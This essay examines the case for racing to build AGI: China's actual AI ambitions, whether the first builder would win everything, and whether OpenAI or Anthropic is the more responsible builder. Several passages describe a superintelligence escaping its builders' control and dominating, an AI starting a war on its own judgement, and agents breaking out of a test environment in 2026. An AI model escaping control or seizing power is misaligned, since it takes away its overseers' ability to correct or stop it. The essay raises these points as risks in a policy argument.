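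The early warnings were mostly about AI in general as a strategic technology. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, key members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI in particular. According to Transformer, the ideas spread among policymakers that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei now both argue that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China.

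Changing the rival from Google to China made the story easier to believe. Altman had to persuade Musk that a new nonprofit would be a better winner than Google, an American company under the same laws. When the rival is China, the contrast between democracy and dictatorship is most of the argument. Outsiders also find it harder to see what a Chinese laboratory is doing. The change wasn't necessarily cynical, since Chinese AI improved enormously between 2015 and 2025 and people would have worried about it more in any case. But evidence that Google was close in 2015 is not evidence about China, so the claim that a rival is close needs new support each time the rival changes.

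### The "AGI Manhattan Project" of 2017

Altman was early to present China as the rival. At a meeting in 2017, he warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and he asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up, according to a New Yorker report described in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

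Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that he made the claim repeatedly. When officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch." Kanchwala writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program.

Futurism takes this to mean that Altman made it all up, which goes further than the official's words. Those words could also describe a sales pitch based on a rumor Altman hadn't checked, and China did publish an ambitious AI plan that year. Still, Altman made a specific claim to people who could investigate it, and he couldn't support it. He had also used the phrase before, in his 2015 email, when he wanted Y Combinator to start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Two years later he attributed a similar project to China and asked the US government to fund the response.

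The episode is weak evidence of what China is doing in 2026, because a claim that was false in 2017 could have become true since. But it does show that a company's word is not enough to establish what its rival is doing, particularly when the company is asking for money.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

The fullest attack on the premise that China will build advanced AI anyway is "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI. He argues that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world through AI was a fiction from the start and in significant ways still is (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that almost everyone promoting the stronger forms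 of the story is in the West and that Chinese discussion of AI differs from it in important respects.

In the strong version of the race story, AI speeds up AI research, and beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will reach such a point, so winning could matter, but he argues that China isn't trying to get there first. He concludes, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that the idea that China is racing "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He adds that many of them stand to gain from it through investment, looser regulation and influence. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States.

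The paper also warns that governments could misjudge each other, which makes its own thesis harder to test. Ó hÉigeartaigh expects some people in each country to want to win a race to superintelligence and others to want only to keep up in an important but normal technology. He thinks both groups will favor some of the same actions. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. If he is right, the size of China's AI budget is poor evidence of whether the country is racing to AGI, or even interested in it.

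Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out much of the evidence about China in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). The Transformer article draws on another paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Much of the case that China isn't racing therefore comes from him and his collaborators, though they rely on public documents and Transformer also interviewed several other specialists.

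### What the Chinese government is doing

According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ initiative, it tries to spread a technology through many industries. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with the country's demographic problems.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious for a national plan, and the Chinese term is less loaded than the English one. Transformer notes that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" would be a more direct translation, which suggests something useful in many industries rather than a machine that overtakes humanity.

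Published plans are limited evidence, because a government secretly trying to build a decisive weapon would probably leave it out of its economic program, just as the US government didn't announce the Manhattan Project. Large amounts of computing power are harder to hide. Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, and The Wire China found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project. These reports are evidence against a state-run race, but American companies are racing with their own data centers, and Chinese companies could do the same.

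According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Zhipu's GLM-4 matched the performance of leading Western models in early 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 did so late that year. China's government responded by putting more effort into getting businesses to use AI. Leaders who believed that the first AGI would decide everything might instead have put enormous resources behind the two companies. The two researchers write that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and doubted that current methods would be enough to reach it.

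Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Transformer a similar account, saying the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its goals five years from now. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that sees AI this way has good reason to want a lot of it, but little reason to risk a catastrophe to get it a few months before anyone else.

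The weakness of this evidence is its age. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described the advisers' views in September 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then, giving anyone who doubted AGI because existing methods seemed inadequate reason to reconsider. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but they also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about it.

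### What Chinese companies are doing

The evidence for a race is stronger among the companies. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, so its statement carries more weight than a startup's would.

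Their spending looks much less like a race. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including the money from its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Anthropic's deal to use the Colossus data centers costs more in two months than Zhipu had raised in its history. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. Amadori and colleagues also point to a planned Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics, though factories and applications could absorb all of it.

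Chinese companies may spend less because they can't spend more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would not make sense for them to bet everything on computing power. This would change if they could buy more chips. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

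Some Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. A country following their approach could be pursuing AGI through a program that looks to Washington like ordinary robotics. Spending on large language models is therefore an imperfect measure of China's ambition to build AGI.

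Chinese models are close to the frontier despite the gap in money. The Wire China credits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the global standard for open-source models, which anyone can download and run. According to *The great AI game*, open-source models consistently catch up with the leading models within a few months. The best Chinese models are therefore probably a few months behind the best American ones, which is close enough to worry an American company that wants to be first.

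It is unclear how far Chinese developers would get alone. *The great AI game* predicts that the pattern will depend on whether leading companies can stop others from reproducing their models more cheaply. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by reproducing American advances, they could stay a few months behind indefinitely but be unable to take the lead. Copying probably doesn't explain all of their progress, though. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, describes Chinese developers as racing to make AI more efficient, more widely used and better integrated with physical machines. Some of that work should also help them build stronger models.

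### Replies to the "fiction" thesis

Perhaps China is not racing now but will start later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024, writing that the picture could change "If and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI". So even one of the best-known advocates of an American race treated Chinese mobilization as something in the future.

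China could change course quickly, because its companies are only months behind and its state can direct capital. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese authorities have told AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets, which suggests that China already regards AI as sensitive. The possibility that China might join a race later is a reason to watch for signs of one, protect the existing lead and start talks early. It is a weaker reason to rush now, especially since Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of a race could push China into one.

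Another reply is that China is already racing commercially. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Some of Trump's officials also define the contest in commercial terms. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had more or less disproved it.

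China is clearly competing to sell AI and use it in industry, and AI+ is a large part of that effort. But the argument for building a catastrophic technology first requires a rival that would otherwise do so. If Chinese companies sell more software or put AI into more factories, American companies lose business, which is an ordinary reason to compete but doesn't justify accepting a risk of extinction.

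Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and places both governments in a "suicide region", where each knows that AGI is unsafe but fears even more that the other will get it first. That could describe some people in Washington. It would describe Chinese leaders only if they believed that AGI was both near and decisive, and their plans and spending so far suggest they don't.

### The nearest rivals are American

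If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Anthropic, Google and xAI would carry on. The claim that there is a close rival is therefore strongest when one American company makes it about another, and public information is enough to check it. But the moral contrast between two American companies is much weaker. OpenAI can't cite Chinese dictatorship as a reason to beat Anthropic. It would have to show that it is more responsible than a company that operates under the same laws and makes similar promises about safety.

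The founders also helped make the premise true for each other. OpenAI, its offshoot Anthropic and Musk's xAI each became another competitor that would keep building AI if the rest stopped.

The claim that someone else will build it anyway also changes when the rivals are American. Any one of these companies can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but that doesn't mean they would all continue if Congress passed a law binding them equally. Such a law would need no treaty and no inspectors in China, and a company that obeyed it would not lose its place to a domestic competitor by doing so.

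Opponents of the law then cite China, since a pause that bound only American companies would give Chinese ones time to catch up. How long the United States could pause without losing its lead depends on how fast Chinese laboratories would advance with no new American models to learn from. If they rely heavily on those models, the pause might be much longer than the current lead of a few months, but otherwise it would have to be brief unless China agreed to pause too.

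## The premise that the first to build it wins everything

On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin told students in Yaroslavl that the leader in artificial intelligence would rule the world. People who think the United States must win an AI race have quoted him ever since. Having a close rival is a reason to hurry only if coming second would be a disaster, and Putin's remark is the best-known claim that it would be. Some of what he said alongside it counts against racing.

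### What Putin told the students

The event was a national lesson for the start of the school year, and the organizers expected more than a million children to watch online. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin's opening remarks were largely about competition. He told the students that some countries had far more people than Russia and much more effective technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty.

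He called AI the future of all humankind and said that it brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict". He then made his famous claim that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He objected to that outcome, saying "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position". He promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it shares its nuclear technology.

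The promise was easy for him to make, since he had just described his country as behind. A country that is unlikely to win also has an obvious reason to oppose a monopoly. He did not explain how a lead in AI would turn into rule over the world, so his remark is evidence of what one head of state believed, or wanted students to believe, but hardly supports the claim itself.

The first reports included most of Putin's remarks but led with the line about ruling the world. Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler...'* (2017) also reported his comments on threats, his objection to monopoly and his promise to share. Fortune ran a similar headline on Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), but Meyer corrected "more excitable outlets" that said Putin planned to take over the world with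 AI.

Later writers mostly used Putin's remarks as an opening and left out his objection to monopoly. WIRED's story, whose opening CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* reproduces, began with a joke about "tips on planetary domination" and went straight to the line about the ruler of the world. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, opened with that line and Putin's mention of threats. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, quoted only the words "will be the ruler of the world", in a report that urges the United States to pursue "decisive technical superiority over China". Drexel was listing leaders who take AI seriously, so the short quotation isn't unfair, but his readers would not learn from it that Putin had objected to anyone gaining a monopoly.

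### From Putin to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Elon Musk replied to the news on Twitter on September 4, 2017, saying he thought competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that striking first was the likeliest way to win. Musk took the contest as seriously as Putin, who saw it as a prize to be won, but Musk saw it as a possible catastrophe.

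By 2024 people were using the claim as a reason for the United States to win. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that superintelligence would give its owner "complete dominance" over everyone else. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. In September the investor Mark Cuban told CNBC that "Whoever wins AI has the best military". Ma (2024) reported the interview under a headline about winning "or we lose everything". Having the best military is much less than ruling the world, and the United States has arguably had the best military for decades.

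In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase many news stories repeated. The comparison fits poorly with the idea that the first to arrive wins everything. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, but the United States won the race to the Moon, and Drexel observes that neither achievement brought its country direct military or economic benefits. R1 also came soon after OpenAI's o1, which is evidence that leads in AI don't last.

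Donald Trump made this claim repeatedly in 2026. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On September 13 he said that winning would help address the technology's risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026), which makes the danger another reason to win. The next day he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

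At the United Nations on September 22, Trump updated the slogan to "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", according to Innocent's *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (2026). A week later he took a fully winner-take-all position, saying he believed this race would have no second place, as reported by the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency (*特朗普：美中两国正在人工智能领域争夺领导地位 在这一领域只会有赢家和输家*, 2026). Like Putin, Trump offered no mechanism, and his slogan doesn't define what winning AI would be or what the winner would then have.

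### How a small lead could become a large one

Aschenbrenner offered probably the best case for the premise in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In his account, AI becomes good enough to do AI research, which lets a small lead grow into a large one, and the leader turns that lead into military or economic dominance.

A company whose AI can do the work of its researchers can run many copies of it at once. The copies produce a better AI, which does the next round of research faster. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI surpassed people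 at most tasks. This part of the argument has fairly good support, though nobody knows how large the speed-up would be or how long it would last.

Suppose one country is three months ahead of its rival, and AI then makes research ten times faster. Three months of research now produces as much progress as two and a half years did before. The leader therefore has a much bigger technological advantage, even though it is still only three months ahead.

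Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

If research went ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, which roughly matches his figures. But he also thinks that "mere months" could be enough, which requires much stronger assumptions. Either research would have to go 80 times faster, so that three months were worth 20 years, or the first superintelligence would have to be decisive almost immediately, for instance by disabling an enemy's forces through hacking.

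The difference matters because the actual lead is short. Trump said in January 2026 that the United States led China "by a lot", and Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, rated this half true because experts measured the lead in months. The rival would go through the same speed-up a few months later, so the leader could keep its advantage for good only by using it against the rival before then.

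### Copying and theft

A lead can't grow if the follower can take whatever the leader invents. Aschenbrenner himself supplies some of the best evidence for this objection. He wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the main algorithms for AGI, and might even steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A country that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took fewer precautions, overtake the country that built the researcher.

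Aschenbrenner concludes that the laboratories must tighten their security, which seems sensible. Until they do, China may also get the first automated researcher that an American company builds, so a company that hurried could give China the technology sooner. Rendall and colleagues cite other analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

Copying has become easy partly because companies sell access to their models, which lets rivals learn from them. But during an intelligence explosion, a company might keep its best model to itself and use it only for research. Rivals would also need chips to run a copy. American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, according to Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). With about a seventh of America's computing power, China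 could run far fewer copies of a stolen model. So theft would probably shrink an American lead without eliminating it, unless China also got more chips.

### From the laboratory to the factory

A country with even a very large lead in research still has to turn it into something that changes the balance of power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways this could happen. Superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defenses and disables an enemy's command systems, or it might make the country's economy grow so fast that others fall far behind.

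The economic route looks slow. Rendall and colleagues report the skeptics' point that brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, applies this to drones in *The Race to What?* (2026). Even with a better model, somebody has to obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished drones to a war.

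Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do this work, including building more robots. He expects growth of tens of percent a year, and thinks the leader's economy would far surpass the others "within at most a decade". But the first robot factories would have to come from ordinary ones, and a decade would give a rival plenty of time to copy the technology. Aschenbrenner also points out that over ten years China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If dominance depends on building things quickly, the country that invents superintelligence first may lose to one that builds faster.

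A cyberweapon would avoid most of these delays because software needs no factory. The case for a quick victory therefore depends on AI being able to defeat a major power, possibly a nuclear-armed one, with few new weapons.

### Nuclear deterrence

A country that can answer any attack with a devastating nuclear strike is very hard to rule. AI might remove that ability by finding and destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, by disabling the networks that control them, or by making missile defense far better. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment assess these possibilities in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)* and conclude that deterrence will probably survive.

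Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that still launched.

The political scientist James Fearon replies in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). He argues that AGI would allow neither a perfect defense nor a reliable "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before it can respond. The attacker would need an extremely complex operation to work without having tested it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside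 networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon's case is the stronger one when the lead is only a few months. Thousands of interceptors per missile would take years to build, and a government that saw the construction would have time to respond. His case is weaker against a machine far more intelligent than the people planning the defense. Rendall and colleagues note that he doubts whether anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. But if, as they suggest, humans guessing how superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them, then Aschenbrenner also has little basis for his confidence that it would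 be "no contest."

The atomic bomb is the nearest historical test. The United States built it first and was the only country with it for four years. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* acknowledges that this gave the country great influence. But the Soviet Union caught up, and President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Atomic bombs couldn't help design better atomic bombs, so the case isn't a close match for an intelligence explosion, but it shows that a country can be first to build the most powerful weapon in history and still spend decades in danger from the country that built it second.

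According to an argument published in Lawfare, the winner of the race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and everyone is in grave danger, whoever wins, if AGI undermines it. The first claim is right, although a winner could still become much richer and dominate countries without nuclear weapons. The second doesn't settle who should win, because people might reasonably care who survives a very dangerous period.

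Leaders may also act on the premise even if it is false. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government that thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack first, even if the rival could not do so. Repeating that the winner takes everything could make such an attack more likely.

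### What a lead consists of

Aschenbrenner assumes that the same country would lead in models, weapons and industry. Kahl argues that AI competition does not have a "single finish line and a single victor" because it covers several fields, and an edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in the others. American companies are ahead in models and computing power, but Chinese companies could gain ground in spreading cheaper models worldwide and in building AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks the two countries will most likely lead in different fields, which he calls an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity.

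When people say that a country leads in AI, Bauschard asks in which capability it leads, by how much and for how long. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October without changing what either country could do to the other. He contrasts this with a case in which China could hack American weapons and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. That lead would matter a great deal, whichever country's model ranked highest.

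Both writers describe AI roughly as it is now, and an advocate of racing can reply that an intelligence explosion would make these distinctions irrelevant. Perhaps it would, since a machine that surpassed people at everything would presumably be good at robotics and manufacturing too. But then the relevant lead would be in automating AI research, so today's rankings are poor evidence of who is winning. Outsiders can't easily measure that lead, because companies do much of this work on models they have not released.

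### First-mover advantage and winner-take-all

The first company to sell a useful kind of AI may gain customers and revenue, but a competitor may still do well a year later. This is a first-mover advantage, which many products have. People often offer evidence for it as though it showed that the winner takes everything, although a winner-take-all race would justify much more risk.

Suppose two countries are competing for benefits worth 100 points, and each has a 50 percent chance of being first. One of them can raise its chance to 70 percent by cutting safety work, but this adds a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with zero. With a first-mover advantage, the winner gets 60 points and the other country 40, while in a winner-take-all race the winner gets all 100.

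| | Careful | Hurrying, if nothing goes wrong | Hurrying, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage (60 and 40) | 50 | 54 | 48.6 |
| Winner-take-all (100 and 0) | 50 | 70 | 63 |

Under a first-mover advantage, hurrying is a mistake because the country expects 48.6 points instead of 50. Under winner-take-all, hurrying looks well worth the risk. The country should accept an added risk of up to about 7 percent in the first case and about 29 percent in the second. These figures make hurrying look better than it is, because they assume that the rival doesn't hurry in response and count a catastrophe as no worse than zero.

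The points here measure one country's benefits. For the moral version of the argument, they would have to measure how well the world does under each winner, but the arithmetic would be the same. Someone who thinks the world would be somewhat worse off if China came first can justify only a small added risk. To justify a large one, they would need to believe that China coming first would ruin nearly everything, and "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is no reason to believe that.

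### Strong enough to win and too strong to control

The winner would also have to control what it built. To disarm a nuclear power, an AI would need to outwit its military, probably in secret and on the first attempt. An AI that could do that might also be able to outwit the company that made it. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". Meyer had written in Fortune, days after Putin's remark, that enormous power could go to whoever developed the leading AI, or to the AI itself.

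Bauschard finds this problem in a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but he expects the same kind of system to serve the Chinese state obediently, for instance by directing drones against democracies. However, he also says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate militarily if they kept it. His warning is consistent, but it means that China would have to solve the control problem as well as finish first in order to win, and so would the United States.

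Even a well-behaved AI might not give its builder dominance. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests that a superintelligence could be unwilling to help its own country disempower others, which would do much to prevent a decisive strategic advantage. A responsible builder might well want its AI to have such scruples, but would then give up the dominance that was supposed to make being first important.

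There may be a range of capability in which an AI is strong enough to defeat a rival but too weak to escape its owner's control. A system that is very good at hacking and poor at long-term planning might fall in that range. Nobody knows how wide the range is, or whether a company in a race would notice when its AI had passed the top of it. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 could not have disarmed a nuclear power, so at least some control failed long before dominance was possible.

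Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the leader might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, and that a two-month lead would be too short for this. But if months can be decisive, as he also believes, a country that is only a few months ahead could lose the race by stopping for six. A country with a two-year lead could stop that long, and it would have much less reason to hurry.

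## The premise that we are the responsible builder

A long lead makes AI safer only if the country or company that holds it chooses to use it for safety work. The argument for building AI first therefore holds only if the builder would use a lead better than its rivals would. Anyone who claims to be that builder has to show better intentions, safety practices or accountability.

A builder has better intentions if it wants AI to benefit everyone, including people in rival countries. It has better safety practice if it tests its models more thoroughly, protects them better and holds back the ones it can't control. It has better accountability if people outside it can find out what it is doing and make it stop.

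A builder can have good intentions, control over its AI, or accountability to outsiders without having the other two. Well-meaning founders can run a careless laboratory, and a laboratory with excellent control over its AI could use it to seize power. Which quality matters most depends on the danger. If an AI might escape its makers, their good intentions hardly help. If a few people might use AI to rule everyone else, better control over the AI makes them more dangerous, and the rest of us need some way to hold them to account.

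### OpenAI's case against Google

In June 2015, a month after his first email about Google, Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", according to Tech Emails, an archive of court exhibits. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk agreed to all of it. The plan was well meant and made safety a requirement, but nobody outside the group could have overruled them.

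By the time OpenAI launched that December, its founders and staff took their moral advantage for granted. When Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make huge counteroffers to his new staff, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he told Musk that the staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the staff that they were badly outgunned but had "right on our side". OpenAI was a few hours old and had no safety record, so these could only be claims about intentions. They were also useful for recruiting. In 2018 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

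Musk mainly feared Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but the email contains no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone. In another email from that month, which OpenAI published, Musk wrote that it is far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Someone who follows that rule will nearly always find a reason to race, though it may be sensible in business.

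In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. On September 20, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected in an email to him and Altman. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," they wrote. "So do we." For the same reason, they did not want a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

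Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. They answered that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him, and that he might keep it whatever he intended now. He had also argued that their freedom to quit would restrain him. They disagreed, because the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their shares.

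Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw", and he left the board the following February. In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis".

Brockman and Sutskever weren't neutral judges of Musk, because they had their own stake in the dispute. Still, the four men agreed about the danger and about Google, and within two years they could not agree on which of them to trust with AGI. Outsiders who have only seen their interviews know much less about them, which is a good reason to give accountability more weight than intentions.

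### Anthropic's case against OpenAI

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei explained that they had helped discover that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and that they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking seriously the care this required. He called the years since then "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. The experiment is a poor one because the two companies compete for the same staff and customers, and each changes what the other does.

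Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for working at the frontier. It argues that some dangers may appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody also has to work with them to produce convincing evidence of it. These are reasons to be near the front, but none of them requires being first. Anthropic acknowledged that this research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for research before releasing it. Amodei told the Council that the delay was roughly six months and that the company didn't want to set off a race. The release of ChatGPT during that period set one off.

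In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that document, the software designer Matuschak finds the reasoning "awfully unpersuasive". He points out that it leaves out the strong incentives to accelerate that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face, and that it doesn't explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

Amodei's answer to the second complaint is the race to the top. In November 2026, he described how it works. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract talented people whom other companies also want. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

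In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also admits to "a real tension", since a leading company can do more to pull the others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes.

This clearly rejects the danger-and-race story as it applies to companies. But two paragraphs later he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is the same story applied to countries. He can hold both views only as long as export controls keep democracies ahead without their companies having to hurry.

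### Did the other companies follow?

The best example of a copied practice is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter protections as models reach defined levels of danger. Amodei told the Council that the other companies followed within a few months. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. The timing roughly supports him, but the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the later policies can't be credited to Anthropic's example alone.

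Better evidence comes from a critic. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's conduct amounts to racing as fast as possible to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and calls this deeply flawed. But the paper also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

In October 2026 Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had a public exchange about Anthropic's record. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with its principles, and Amodei listed nine sacrifices it had made for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model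 lead". His list also included support for a California safety law, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The decisions are fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence for the race to the top, which depends on rivals following. Amodei himself notes that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, so competition seems to discourage those safeguards.

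Mowshowitz reports Calvin's charges and summarizes the replies:

| What Calvin criticized | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown |
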